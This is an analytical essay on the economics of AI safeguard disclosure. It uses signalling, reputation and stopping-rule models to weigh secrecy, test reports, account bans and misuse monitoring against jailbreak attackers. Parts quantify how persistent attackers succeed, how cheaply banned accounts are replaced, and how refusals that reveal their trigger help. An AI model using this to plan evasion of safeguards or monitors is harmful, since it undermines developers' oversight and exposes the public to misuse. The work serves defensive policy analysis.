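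When success is worth 1,000 to attackers, secrecy deters them only if they think that at most one defence in 500 is weak. Even the best partial disclosure is barely better than publishing everything, because a report would no longer deter these attackers if it rated more than a tiny fraction of weak defences as strong.

*Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence*, by Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn (2026), contains a similar result. In a Colonel Blotto game, two generals divide their troops between battlefields without seeing each other's choice. In the paper's version, the attacking soldiers then decide whether to obey or desert. Each defender can capture one attacker, and the attackers take a battlefield if any of them gets through. Soldiers desert if they think their chance of capture exceeds their tolerance for risk, which both generals know.

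Suppose there are four attackers and two defenders. Three attackers are sent left, where both defenders are waiting, and one is sent right, which is undefended. If the attackers know how both sides have divided their troops but not where they themselves will be sent, each sees a 50 per cent chance of capture. If they will accept at most a 40 per cent chance, they all desert. The defending side should not tell them their postings, because the attacker sent right would then know that nobody was there and attack.

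With a tolerance of 50 per cent, the advice reverses. Soldiers who know only the overall risk all attack and take both battlefields. If they know their postings, the three on the left desert because they face a two-thirds chance of capture, so the attackers take only the right.

Mott and colleagues prove that, for these two levels of information, if the soldiers' tolerance is below the ratio of defenders to attackers, telling them their postings can only hurt the defender, and otherwise it can only help. In an earlier version of the model, the tolerance was the reward from attacking divided by the penalty for capture. A larger reward therefore raises the tolerance and eventually makes openness the better policy, as it does in the table when V rises. In both models, concealment works when the average risk is enough to deter the attacker and backfires when it is not.

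In a third case, the soldiers know only the odds with which each general chooses a deployment. There may then be no equilibrium. With two soldiers on each side, there is none when the tolerance is at least one half but less than two thirds. In that range, the defender can't guarantee deterrence and the attacker can't safely ignore the possibility of it, so each general may keep adjusting to the other.

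### What a defender's own choices give away

In the examples so far, the developer controls what attackers learn, but real defenders also reveal information through their actions. Powell (2007), *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studies this problem in protecting sites from terrorists. The defender knows how vulnerable the sites are and divides resources between them, and the attacker then decides where to strike. Spending more on a very vulnerable site reduces the damage if someone attacks it, but it may also tell the attacker that the site is vulnerable.

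Powell finds that a defender usually does better to hide which sites are vulnerable than to give them extra protection. If extra spending achieves no more at a vulnerable site than at a safer one, the defender pools, dividing resources in the same way however vulnerable the sites are. The attacker learns nothing from the allocation, but the weakest site gets no extra help. If vulnerable sites are easier to improve, the defender may do better to protect them, even though this reveals something about which sites are vulnerable.

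An AI company that discovers a serious gap in its biological safeguards faces the same choice if the remedy is visible, such as new identity checks for biology questions. But a company can often retrain a classifier without announcing it, which removes most of the dilemma. The gap may also take unusually few resources to close, which is Powell's exception. His result is therefore rarely a reason for AI companies to leave a gap open, though it is a reason to repair it quietly.

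*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a game in which the defender, rather than the attacker, is uncertain. The defender doesn't know the attacker's preferences and divides resources between locations before the attacker picks one. In equilibrium the defender sometimes leaves a location undefended, and may even prefer it to be more vulnerable when reducing the risk there would be free, because this can draw attackers away from somewhere more important. This strategy is harder to apply to AI misuse, since someone who wants help with a pathogen is unlikely to switch to writing phishing emails because that is easier.

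*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) models a defender who is either weak or strong and an attacker who doesn't know which. In each period, the defender invests in either short-term protection, such as police patrols, or longer-lasting equipment. She then describes the investment truthfully, describes it falsely or says nothing. The attacker updates his belief about her strength and decides whether to attack. If he attacks, he also learns from the result. Truthful disclosure costs the defender nothing, secrecy costs 1 and deception costs 2.

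Their main example has two periods. The attacker begins 90 per cent sure that the defender is weak and values the target at 20. Patrols hold the chance of a successful attack to one in three for a weak defender and one in five for a strong one, so an attack on them is worth about 6.7 and 4 respectively, before costs. The results depend on what an attack costs:

| Cost of an attack | What happens in equilibrium |
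|---|---|
| 2 | The attacker always attacks, and both types tell the truth |
| 4 | The strong type pays for secrecy in the first period, and the attacker leaves her alone in the second |
| 6 | The strong type stays silent in the first period, and the weak type copies her one time in three |
| 8 | The attacker never attacks, and both types tell the truth |

When an attack costs 4, the strong defender hides her investment, but hiding it reveals her strength, because the weak defender doesn't consider hiding worth the cost. This separating equilibrium supports secrecy about particular measures but not about strength.

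When an attack costs 6, silence gives the weak defender some protection. If she stays silent one time in three, an attacker who sees silence should think the defender is weak with probability 0.75. His expected gain from attacking then equals the cost, so he is indifferent, and he attacks 17 times in 20. He always attacks a defender who speaks, so the overall chance of a first-period attack is 94 per cent, which means that doubt prevents only 6 per cent of first-period attacks in this example.

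These results come from numerical examples and depend on the parameters chosen. Zhuang and colleagues also find cases in which deception benefits the defender, but only when she is hiding her costs. The result for attacks that take few resources seems the most useful for AI safeguards, because it doesn't depend on the details. If an attack is worthwhile against both types of defender, the attacker will ignore anything the defender says or hides.

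### The weak developer's temptation

The policy that cut attacks to 37.5 per cent requires a developer with a weak defence to publish a "weak" rating three times in four. Each "weak" rating brings an attack that a "strong" rating would have prevented. A developer free to choose the rating after learning how strong its defence is would always publish "strong". The result would be pooling, where attackers learn nothing from the rating, and they would attack every time. Partial disclosure therefore needs commitment, meaning that something must hold the developer to the policy after it learns that its defence is weak.

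This problem doesn't arise in a zero-sum game like Pan and colleagues', because the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees the defender the value of the game even if the attacker knows the strategy. Safeguards aren't a zero-sum game, because the attacker's wasted fees and hours don't benefit the developer, and both would prefer the attacker to stay away from a strong defence.

Concealment is also hard to sustain when developers can prove how strong their defences are. Suppose that a third of developers have defences that fail against one attack in ten, a third against three in ten, and a third against five in ten. If nobody publishes anything, attackers expect an average failure rate of three in ten. The developers with the best defences publish to prove that theirs are better than this. The average among the rest is now four in ten, so the middle group publishes too. Everyone can then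 infer that a silent developer belongs to the worst group. Economists call this unravelling, and Baliga and Sjöström cite a 1981 paper by Grossman as an example.

Unravelling happens only if developers with strong defences gain something by disclosing that strength. If every attacker has a cutoff of 0.2 and the prior is 0.1, secrecy already protects every developer. A developer with a strong defence then gains nothing by publishing, and even a small drawback is enough to keep it silent. But real attackers differ in how much they value success. Those with a V of 1,000 would attack a silent developer, so a strong developer has a reason to disclose. When it does, weak developers lose the secrecy that protected them from less motivated attackers.

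Customers and regulators also want evidence of safety, which adds to the pressure. *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) shows that well-protected computer systems can deter attackers by signalling their strength, because attackers after money tend to turn to easier targets. The public may benefit less than the company if the same attacker moves on to a competitor's model.

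Baliga and Sjöström describe a situation in which unravelling stops. A big power doesn't know whether a small one has acquired advanced weapons. The small power decides whether to invest in them, learns whether the investment worked, and then allows or refuses inspections. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack. It may be a dove that never attacks an unarmed country, a hawk that attacks even an armed one, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the other side is unarmed. The small power's type is also hidden. It is probably normal, but there is a small chance that it is "crazy" and might pass its weapons to terrorists.

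An inspection can prove that the small power has weapons, but not that it is normal rather than crazy. In the equilibrium with full ambiguity, the small power never allows inspections, because if it revealed its weapons, the big power would conclude that it was crazy and become more likely to attack. Armed and unarmed countries both refuse, so refusing doesn't look like weakness. The game also has an equilibrium with full disclosure, in which armed countries allow inspections and opportunists attack those that refuse.

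In a third equilibrium, the big power sends either a tough or a conciliatory message. Some opportunists send the tough one because they want to know whether an attack is safe, and the small power responds by investing in weapons and revealing any it gets. Hawks and doves have already decided whether to attack, so they send the conciliatory message, which leaves it unclear whether the small power is armed.

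Strong safeguards don't frighten attackers into striking first, but they can reveal capabilities that an AI company would rather hide. Unusually heavy safeguards around one subject suggest that the underlying model is unusually capable there, which raises the attacker's estimate of V. A company might stay quiet about its safeguards for that reason, so its silence would be weaker evidence of a poor defence. But silence only hides the model's capabilities if attackers can't learn about them elsewhere, and AI companies usually advertise them.

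In the model, doubt can also reduce investment. The small power invests if the chance of attack, times the chance that the investment works, times the value of the weapons in a war, exceeds the cost. Under full disclosure it always invests, because opportunists will attack if they see that it is unarmed. Under ambiguity a normal small power may invest less often, because doubt already gives it some protection. Baliga and Sjöström see this as an advantage of ambiguity, since it can mean fewer dangerous weapons. For AI safeguards it is a drawback, because a developer whose weak defence is protected by other developers' strong ones has less reason to improve it.

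### What independent test reports change

An independent tester could supply the missing commitment. If a developer agrees before the test that the result will be published whatever it is, the developer can't change a "weak" result to "strong" afterwards. A test that passes every strong defence and a quarter of weak ones would then produce the policy that cuts attacks to 37.5 per cent, and would deter more attackers than a perfect test.

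The agreement has to cover every test. Suppose that a developer with a weak defence can take this test three times and publish only a pass. If the attempts are independent, the developer will pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58. An attacker who sees a pass should then put the probability that the defence is weak at 0.37, well above the cutoff of 0.2, and will attack. Passes are therefore much less informative if nobody outside the developer knows how many tests it commissioned.

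If developers can choose whether to publish an accurate test of their defences, secrecy will probably unravel. Developers with strong defences publish because the test proves their strength, and attackers then treat silence as a sign of weakness. Confidentiality agreements of the kind that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise slow this down, because when a company prevents all its testers from speaking, attackers can't tell whether the testers found much or little.

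Attackers also have other sources of evidence. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser study a nation that may be building a nuclear bomb and an enemy that may destroy its facilities. If the nation has no bomb, it can avoid an attack by allowing inspections. If the nation refuses inspections, the enemy has to rely on imperfect intelligence. The game has a single equilibrium, which may be pooling or separating. An AI company's attackers would similarly rely on rumours and jailbreaks that outsiders have published. The better this evidence is, the less the company gains by refusing a test.

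In the example, a rule that forced every developer to publish accurate results would help less motivated attackers without stopping the most motivated ones, if the number of weak defences stayed the same. If the prior were 0.1, attackers with a V of 10 would go from never attacking to attacking the one developer in ten whose defence was weak. Attackers with a V of 1,000 would make far fewer attempts but succeed just as many times, because the attempts they gave up would have failed.

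But Baliga and Sjöström's result about investment suggests that compulsory reports would reduce the number of weak defences. If they cut the share of weak defences from 50 per cent to 30, attacks would fall to 30 per cent, which is lower than any partial disclosure could achieve at the original share. Finding out whether companies would respond that strongly requires empirical evidence, which none of these models provides.

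None of this requires a report to describe a safeguard's design. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) criticise the common counterterrorism view that governments should withhold anything that might help terrorists. They say this view has led to a harmful growth in secrecy. A published failure rate, unlike technical detail about the failures, only helps an attacker decide whether to try.

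Developers can signal how severe their penalties are as well as how strong their defences are. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) model a defender who can retaliate against cyberattacks but can't always tell who was responsible. In some equilibria, the defender deters attackers by sending noisy signals about its ability to retaliate. In another, its signals lead the attacker to attack more, but the defender still ends up better off. A company that is vague about how often it detects misuse and how it responds is sending a noisy signal about K, but it is unclear from these results whether this would reduce attacks.

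## The case that repeated attempts wear uncertainty away

Most examples that favour concealment give the attacker a single attempt. A real attacker who fails can rephrase the request, open another account or try again later. Sceptics argue that an attacker learns about the defence from each failure, so uncertainty only delays a persistent one.

### What an attacker learns from failing

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. If the attacker believes that the defence is weak with probability w, the odds of weakness are w / (1 − w). A failure is certain against a strong defence and has probability 1 − q against a weak one, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1 − q after each failure. If attempts are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the chances of the next, the odds after n failures are

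w / (1 − w) × (1 − q)^n.

Suppose that w is 0.5 and q is 0.02, so that one attempt in fifty succeeds against a weak defence. The first failure lowers the attacker's belief that the defence is weak only from 50 per cent to 49.5, but the belief falls to about 27 per cent after 50 failures and 12 per cent after 100.

### When to give up

Suppose also that V is 1,000, c is 1 and K is 0. The cutoff belief is then

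w* = 1 / (0.02 × 1,000) = 0.05.

In the game with one attempt, the attacker tries if w is above w*. The same rule is optimal when the attacker can try as often as they like. Above the cutoff, making one more attempt and then stopping has a positive expected payoff, so stopping immediately can't be optimal.

Below the cutoff, the next attempt loses money on average, and what the attacker learns from it can't make up for the loss. A success ends the campaign, and a failure lowers the belief further, which makes every later attempt a worse bet. Continuing therefore means making a series of attempts that each lose money on average, so the attacker does better to stop. An oil company, by contrast, may drill a well that will probably be dry in order to learn about the rest of the field. A penalty for failure raises w* but doesn't change the argument. If a jailbreak would bring further gains later,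 V should include them.

The odds start at 1, and a belief of 0.05 corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. After 145 failures the belief is 5.07 per cent, so the attacker tries again. After 146 it is 4.98 per cent, and they give up. By then they would have broken a weak defence with probability

1 − 0.98^146 ≈ 0.95.

The attacker's expected payoff from the whole campaign is about 377. An attacker who knew the defence's type would never attack a strong one and would attack a weak one until it gave way, which would give an expected payoff of 475. Uncertainty reduces the attacker's expected payoff by about a fifth, but only one weak defence in twenty survives because of it.

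That last figure is approximately the share of weak defences that the best partial disclosure could rate as strong, because in both cases the attacker either becomes certain that the defence is weak or ends up at the cutoff. Even if a developer conceals everything, a persistent attacker therefore learns roughly as much from repeated attempts as it would have from a careful report.

### How persistence grows with the prize

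The table keeps w at 0.5, q at 0.02 and c at 1.

| V | w* | Attempts before giving up | Chance of breaking a weak defence | Cost of a futile campaign, as a share of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 146 | 94.8% | 14.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 263 | 99.5% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 377 | 99.95% | 0.38% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 491 | 99.995% | 0.05% |

Each tenfold rise in V adds only about 114 attempts, because every failure reduces the odds by the same proportion. The attacker therefore doesn't need to be very rich, only interested enough to make a few hundred attempts. A weak defence that is harder to break forces more attempts. If q is 0.0002 and V is 1,000,000, the attacker makes about 26,500 attempts before giving up, but these cost less than 3 per cent of the prize.

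A reputation for strength helps against less motivated attackers. If the attacker starts with w at 0.1 instead of 0.5 and V is 1,000, they give up after 37 attempts, and a weak defence survives nearly half the time. If V is 1,000,000, the same reputation means the attacker gives up after 382 attempts instead of 491, but a weak defence still falls in more than 99.9 per cent of cases.

A defence that never fails ends all these campaigns, and the attacker gains nothing. One that occasionally fails may not end them, because an attempt can be worth its cost even to an attacker who is sure that the defence is strong. With V at 1,000,000 and c at 1, a strong defence must fail less than once in a million attempts to make the attacker stop. The larger the prize, the less often a strong defence can fail if it is to stop the attacker, and the attacker's doubt about its strength does not relax this requirement.

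Doubt can even prolong an attack. The attacker in the example knows that a weak defence fails one time in fifty, so 146 failed attempts are fairly strong evidence that the defence is not weak. Suppose instead that the attacker considers every success chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n failed attempts, the probability that the next one succeeds is 1 / (n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. This probability shrinks slowly because failed attempts never quite rule out a defence that gives way one time in several thousand. The attacker now persists for about 1,000 attempts if V is 1,000, and for about a million if V is 1,000,000. A developer who keeps even the plausible range of failure rates secret may encourage such persistence.

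### Defenders who fight to look strong

This argument assumes that the defence is passive. A developer with weak safeguards could make a special effort against early attackers, for example by having staff read flagged conversations overnight, or by tightening its classifiers even though this would annoy honest customers. If a weak defence stops early attempts as reliably as a strong one, failures give the attacker no reason to change its initial belief.

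Economists worked out when such an effort is worthwhile by studying shops. In a game that Reinhard Selten devised, a chain store faces a series of challengers, one in each town. A challenger gets 0 by staying out, gains b (between 0 and 1) if the chain gives way, and loses 1 − b if the chain fights with ruinous price cuts. The chain gets a, which is more than 1, if nobody challenges it, 0 if it gives way, and −1 if it fights. In the last town, the chain gives way because there are no later challengers to frighten off. The challenger in the second-last town can foresee this and knows that the chain would gain nothing by fighting there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every challenger enters, and the chain can't frighten off later challengers by fighting the first few.

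Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt reverses this result. They add a small probability that the chain is strong, meaning that it actually prefers fighting. When n challengers remain, including the current one, that challenger stays out if

1 − w > b^n,

where 1 − w is the current belief that the chain is strong. A weak chain would fight for certain at that point if 1 − w were at least b^(n−1), because giving way once would reveal its weakness to everyone still to come. With b at one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance of strength keeps challengers out as long as more than ten remain.

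The bluff weakens near the end. Suppose three challengers remain and they think there is a 10 per cent chance that the chain is strong. The next one enters, because 10 per cent is below the threshold of one eighth. A weak chain now fights one time in three. A challenger who sees a fight should raise the probability of strength from 10 per cent to 25, and one who sees the chain give way knows that it is weak. MIT's lecture slides *Reputation Effects* point out that the length of this final stretch depends on the initial belief, not the length of the series, so in a long series the reputation lasts for nearly all of it.

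It also requires patience. Kreps and Wilson find that a weak chain gives way to the first challenger if it values next period's profits at less than 1 / (a + 1) of this period's. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise find that a reputation is worth more when the defender has a longer future and cares more about it. Their chain never enjoys fighting, but it can deter challengers who suspect it might be following a fixed rule of always fighting. Some deterrence remains even as that suspicion shrinks towards zero. But in their model, some markets can be so lucrative that challengers enter even when certain of a fight.

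This exception matters for safeguards. Suppose a weak defence lets every attempt through unless the developer makes a special effort, which always stops the attempt. Dividing the attacker's payoffs by V gives 1 − c/V for success and −c/V for failure, so b is 1 − c/V. If V is 10 and c is 1, a 10 per cent belief that the defence is strong deters attackers as long as at least 22 of them remain. If V is 1,000, at least 2,302 must remain, and if V is 1,000,000, the number is about 2.3 million. A large AI company may well expect thousands of attackers, so the bluff might still work when V is 1,000. It looks very hard to sustain for the most valuable targets, because the attacker loses almost nothing from a failed attempt compared with the gain from a successful one.

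A chain store can also always cut its prices, whereas a developer with a weak classifier can't choose to make the next jailbreak fail. Some of its extra effort will fail to stop attacks. In the Kreps and Wilson equilibrium, a store that gives way to an entrant once permanently loses its reputation for toughness. A published jailbreak may do much the same to a developer's reputation until the developer can show convincingly that it has fixed the problem.

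Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with an extension in which every challenger may privately know that the chain is weak and still stay out, provided that none of them is sure the others know. The chain has to fight any challenger who enters to protect its reputation among the rest, and no challenger wants to be the one it fights. Similarly, an attacker who has privately learned that a company's safeguards are poor could face the same vigorous response as a newcomer.

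Kreps and Wilson find the same equilibrium in the chain-store game whether the chain faces many challengers or a single one that keeps returning, as long as the chain knows the returning challenger's payoffs. If the chain doesn't know them, the challenger also has a reason to build a reputation. Some challengers profit even from a fight and always enter, and weaker ones imitate them for a while. The game becomes a war of attrition, in which each side takes losses in the hope that the other will give up first. A well-resourced attacker has an advantage here, since a weak developer that expects the attempts to continue whatever it does has less reason to keep spending on resistance.

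### What a reputation is worth

The chain-store equilibrium belongs to one game, but Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a guarantee that covers every equilibrium of a broad class of games. It concerns the Stackelberg payoff, which is what the defender could get by publicly committing to the best fixed action. If opponents give any positive probability to a defender who always takes that action, a sufficiently patient defender gets nearly the Stackelberg payoff. Manea explains in the slides *Reputation* that if opponents rule out such a defender, theory predicts very little, because a patient player can end up with any payoff above a certain minimum.

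The proof counts how many times challengers can enter by mistake. In the chain-store example with b = 1/2 and a = 2, suppose challengers initially think there is a one in a thousand chance that the chain always fights. A challenger enters only if they think the overall probability of a fight is at most one half. If the chain then fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability they assign to it always fighting. Nine doublings raise that probability from one in a thousand to more than one half, after which nobody enters. A chain that always fights therefore faces at most nine challenges in any equilibrium.

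At worst they all come at the start, and the chain loses 1 in each of the first nine periods and gains 2 in every period afterwards. If d is the value of next period's profits relative to this period's, the average payoff per period is at least

(1 − d^9) × (−1) + d^9 × 2.

This is 1.97 if d is 0.999 and 1.74 if d is 0.99, close to the Stackelberg payoff of 2, but only 0.16 if d is 0.9. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that the result depends heavily on this patience, since the defender must expect to keep playing for a very long time. A company that will replace its model in a few months may not care much about that model's reputation, although it may care about the company's own reputation.

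The guarantee also assumes that opponents see what the defender does, but according to *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), noisy results can be enough. A very patient defender can still do about as well as if it had committed to a strategy, if those results eventually distinguish one strategy from another. A safeguard that fails silently, or a review that users never hear about, may not meet that condition. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) describes a later proof by Mailath, Martin Cripps and Larry Samuelson that reputations in such games are temporary. The defender may do well for a long time, but opponents eventually learn its type.

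Finally, the 1989 theorem assumes a series of short-lived opponents who each care only about the present. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives a generally lower guarantee for games without that restriction. A state-backed group that can plan over years is much closer to the unrestricted case, so the stronger 1989 guarantee is most relevant to casual attackers.

### Attackers who watch each other

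An attacker can also learn from other people's failures. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models a regime of unknown strength, such as a currency peg, that many speculators can attack repeatedly. In each period the regime falls if the share of speculators who attack is at least as large as its strength. Each speculator has some private information about that strength and gets more over time. Attacking pays only if the regime falls in that period, so each speculator must guess what the others will do.

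In the first period some speculators always attack, and regimes below a certain strength fall. If the regime survives, everybody knows that its strength is above that threshold, and knows that everybody else knows it. Nobody attacks again unless new information arrives.

Surviving an attack is evidence that a regime is strong, but that evidence gradually counts for less as speculators receive new private information. If their initial opinion of the regime was favourable enough, sufficiently precise new information makes another attack possible. If it was poor, their first attack is so aggressive that no other follows if the regime survives. In the favourable case, quiet phases in which an attack is impossible may be followed by dangerous ones in which an attack is possible but not certain. An outsider who knew the regime's strength might be able to predict whether it will eventually fall,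 but not when the attacks will come. Angeletos and colleagues add that a central bank can prolong the quiet phases by making attacks more expensive, though this may become more than the bank can afford as speculators learn more.

A jailbreak usually needs only one successful attacker, so attackers of AI safeguards mostly don't face this coordination problem. (An exception might be a flood of suspicious conversations that overwhelms the human reviewers.) But new information can restart an individual campaign too. If the attacker who gave up after 146 failures hears a rumour that is twice as likely to circulate when the defence is weak, the odds double. Their belief that it is weak rises from 5 per cent to about 9.5, and they make another 35 attempts. A safeguard that has seen few attacks for months may therefore face a new wave after a leak or a critical report.

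Angeletos and colleagues also let speculators see roughly how large past attacks were. Speculators can then learn from a failed attack how close the regime came to falling, and they may attack again immediately.

For jailbreaks, sharing mainly saves attackers work. Suppose that ten attackers each value success at 1,000 and face the same defence as before. If they work separately, they make up to 1,460 attempts in total on a strong defence. If they pool everything and act as a team, success is worth 10,000 to the group, and they give up after 263 attempts. The team breaks a weak defence 99.5 per cent of the time, and all ten then benefit. If they share results but each acts in their own interests, nobody tries once their shared belief that the defence is weak drops below 5 per cent. They then make at most 146 attempts between them, possibly more slowly, since each would prefer the others to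 make the attempts.

Real attackers probably share their results selectively. Someone with a working jailbreak has a reason to keep it secret, because the developer will try to fix it once it becomes public. A lack of published successes is therefore weaker evidence that the defence is strong than a complete record of failures would be.

### Limits, changes and related failures

Limiting attempts per account protects well against people who struggle to get a second account, but not against a well-resourced attacker, unless losing accounts also carries a serious penalty. Advocates of concealment can point out that an attacker limited to 20 attempts breaks a weak defence only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one who makes 146. But eight accounts provide 160 attempts, which is more than the attacker needs. Even if buying accounts doubles the cost of each attempt to 2, the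 attacker still makes 109 attempts and breaks a weak defence 89 per cent of the time.

Attempts also give the developer information. In Huang and Zhu's game, each side is unsure of the other's type and updates its belief from the other's actions. When they applied the model to an industrial control system, the defender did best, and the attacker worst, when each knew the other's type. Reducing both sides' uncertainty at the same time may therefore favour the defender.

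The defence can also change during the campaign, which makes old failures less relevant. In the examples here, this protects the system only when the changes improve the defence, because unpredictability alone doesn't make the attacker give up. Suppose that after each attempt there is a 1 per cent chance that the developer replaces the defence with a new one, which is equally likely to be weak or strong. The attacker's belief that the defence is weak then stops falling at about 19 per cent. They remain uncertain, but they never give up because 19 per cent is above the cutoff of 5. If the changes only turn a weak defence into a strong one, again with a 1 per cent chance after each attempt, the attacker stops after 89 attempts and breaks an initially weak defence only 63 per cent of the time.

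Angeletos and colleagues find something similar when the regime's strength changes in ways that speculators can't see. Surviving past attacks no longer proves that its strength is above any particular level, so the most pessimistic speculators may attack in every period. If everyone can see the changes, a bad enough one makes an attack inevitable.

Changes to the defence can also destroy an attacker's progress. Hammar and colleagues model an intruder who takes over servers one at a time, with the same chance of success on each attack. The defender can recover all the servers at once, but this interrupts service for honest clients. Similarly, a developer that retrains a classifier may undo weeks of an attacker's preparation, which amounts to raising c.

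The most serious reply is that attempts may not be independent, since fifty versions of one idea may all fail for the same reason. Suppose that only 40 per cent of weak defences are vulnerable to anything this attacker knows how to do. Against those, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.02, as before, and against the rest it always fails. The attacker now gives up after 78 attempts, by which point they would have broken about 32 per cent of weak defences. If they have not succeeded by then, they still think there is a 41 per cent chance that the defence is weak. They stop while still largely uncertain, because the remaining weaknesses are mostly ones they don't know how to use.

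More attempts wouldn't help this attacker much. Even with an unlimited prize, they could break at most 40 per cent of weak defences. But a rich attacker can raise that ceiling by hiring people with different skills, so the protection depends on whether the necessary skill is scarce.

Failures can also be related in a way that helps the attacker. If a refusal shows which part of a request triggered it, the next attempt is more likely to succeed. The proof that the attacker should stop at w* then no longer holds, because it assumed that a failure could only lower the attacker's estimate of their chances. An attempt that loses money on average may be worth making for the information it provides, so the attacker may rationally continue well past w*.

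## The case for penalties and fast repair

The sceptics' calculation assumes that an attacker who fails loses only a fee and some time, and that a successful jailbreak keeps its full value. Advocates of penalties and fast repair accept the calculation but argue that a developer can make both assumptions false.

### How a penalty changes the stopping point

In the sceptics' example, w is 0.5, q is 0.02 and c is 1, and an attacker with a V of 1,000 who faces no penalty gives up after 146 attempts. Now suppose each failure also brings an expected penalty, K, of 9. The cutoff belief becomes

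w* = (c + K) / (q·(V + K)) = 10 / (0.02 × 1,009) ≈ 0.4955.

The attacker's belief starts at 0.5, just above the cutoff, so they make one attempt. If it fails, their belief drops to 0.4949 and they stop. A weak defence now survives 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent before.

The same penalty does little when V is 100,000. The cutoff is then 0.005, and the attacker makes 263 attempts. To find the penalty that prevents even the first attempt, set w* equal to w and solve for K:

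K = (w·q·V − c) / (1 − w·q).

This gives about 9.1 when V is 1,000 and about 1,009 when V is 100,000.

| V | K | w* | Attempts before giving up | Chance of breaking a weak defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.05 | 146 | 94.8% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.496 | 1 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.0005 | 377 | 99.95% |
| 100,000 | 9 | 0.005 | 263 | 99.5% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 146 | 94.8% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.249 | 55 | 67% |
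| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.496 | 1 | 2% |

For large prizes, the required penalty is close to w·q·V, or about 1 per cent of V in this example. A fixed penalty, such as losing an account, therefore deters attackers whose V is below some level but barely affects well-resourced attackers, whose V is far higher.

The attacker's doubt still helps the developer, because the required penalty is roughly proportional to w. If the attacker knew that the defence was weak, the developer would need a K of 19.4 instead of 9.1 to protect a prize of 1,000.

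Penalties also let a strong defence fail more often and still deter attackers. An attacker who is certain the defence is strong keeps trying if the defence's failure rate is above (c + K) / (V + K). With V at 1,000,000, a penalty K of 1,000 raises this limit from one failure in a million attempts to about one in a thousand.

### What sets the penalty

Developers who detect a failed attempt most often respond by closing the account. Many websites try to make new accounts hard to get by sending a code to a phone number. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of getting around this check in 197 countries. Sellers typically charge less than 30 US cents for a throwaway number, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs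 "absolutely trivial".

If the units in the example are dollars, an attacker pursuing a $100,000 prize would have to lose more than 3,000 such numbers per failed attempt before staying away. An account also requires a subscription and a means of payment, but resellers reduce that cost too. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a grey market that sells access to leading AI models at 70 to 90 per cent below subscription prices, partly through fraudulent registration. (Okta sells identity-checking software, so it has an interest in the problem.)

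The supply of accounts doesn't seem to limit attackers much either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced each one Anthropic banned. Its customers were AI developers who wanted to copy Claude's abilities, but someone seeking dangerous help could presumably buy access the same way.

Identity checks make a replacement account more expensive. The University of Cambridge reports that fake accounts are cheap to verify in the US and UK but much more expensive in Japan and Australia, because of the price of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. But sellers can get through identity checks. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists a shop offering TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's real-name check. An identity check may therefore only raise the price for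 a rich attacker.

A ban is much more effective against an attacker who can't come back. Suppose the developer detects one failed attempt in ten and bans the attacker permanently. Even an attacker who would never give up breaks a weak defence only 17 per cent of the time, because the ban usually comes first. If the attacker can return with a 30-cent phone number, the expected penalty is only 3 cents per failed attempt. The developer could detect more attempts by flagging more accounts, but this would also catch more innocent users.

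Criminal prosecution can produce a penalty large enough to deter repeated attempts. If an attacker would pay $1 million to avoid prison and believes each failed attempt carries a one in a thousand chance of it, K is $1,000. At that K, an attacker with a V of $100,000 tries once and stops.

The most capable attackers are often the hardest to prosecute. A group working for a foreign state can usually ignore the police of the country where the AI company operates, and its account may be in someone else's name. Exposure could still hurt the group if it revealed other operations or methods. But the group can limit that loss by using separate accounts and equipment, so K may be small for the attackers with the largest V.

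### Catching one query in a hundred

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a plan against bioterrorism that relies heavily on the threat of legal consequences. He wrote it for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current models. The plan assumes that developers may never make individual models much harder to jailbreak, and that a small team without top experts would need hundreds, possibly thousands, of answers to build a biological weapon.

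The developer first removes sensitive biology from the training data of its main model. It then offers a separate biology model, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who prove their identity with something like a passport. Several different monitoring systems check each exchange, and human experts read the most suspicious ones. If the experts find an attempt to build a weapon, the developer bans the user permanently and reports them to the FBI. The developer also permanently bans users who only try to jailbreak the model, and may sue them.

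The monitors don't have to be very reliable. Suppose that humans can read only the most suspicious 0.1 per cent of queries, and that a skilled attacker's harmful query has a 5 per cent chance of being among them. If the attacker needs 100 queries and the checks are independent, the developer catches them before they finish with probability

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994.

This result holds even if the attacker knows the odds. An attacker who knows that the monitors miss nineteen in twenty harmful queries still expects to lose.

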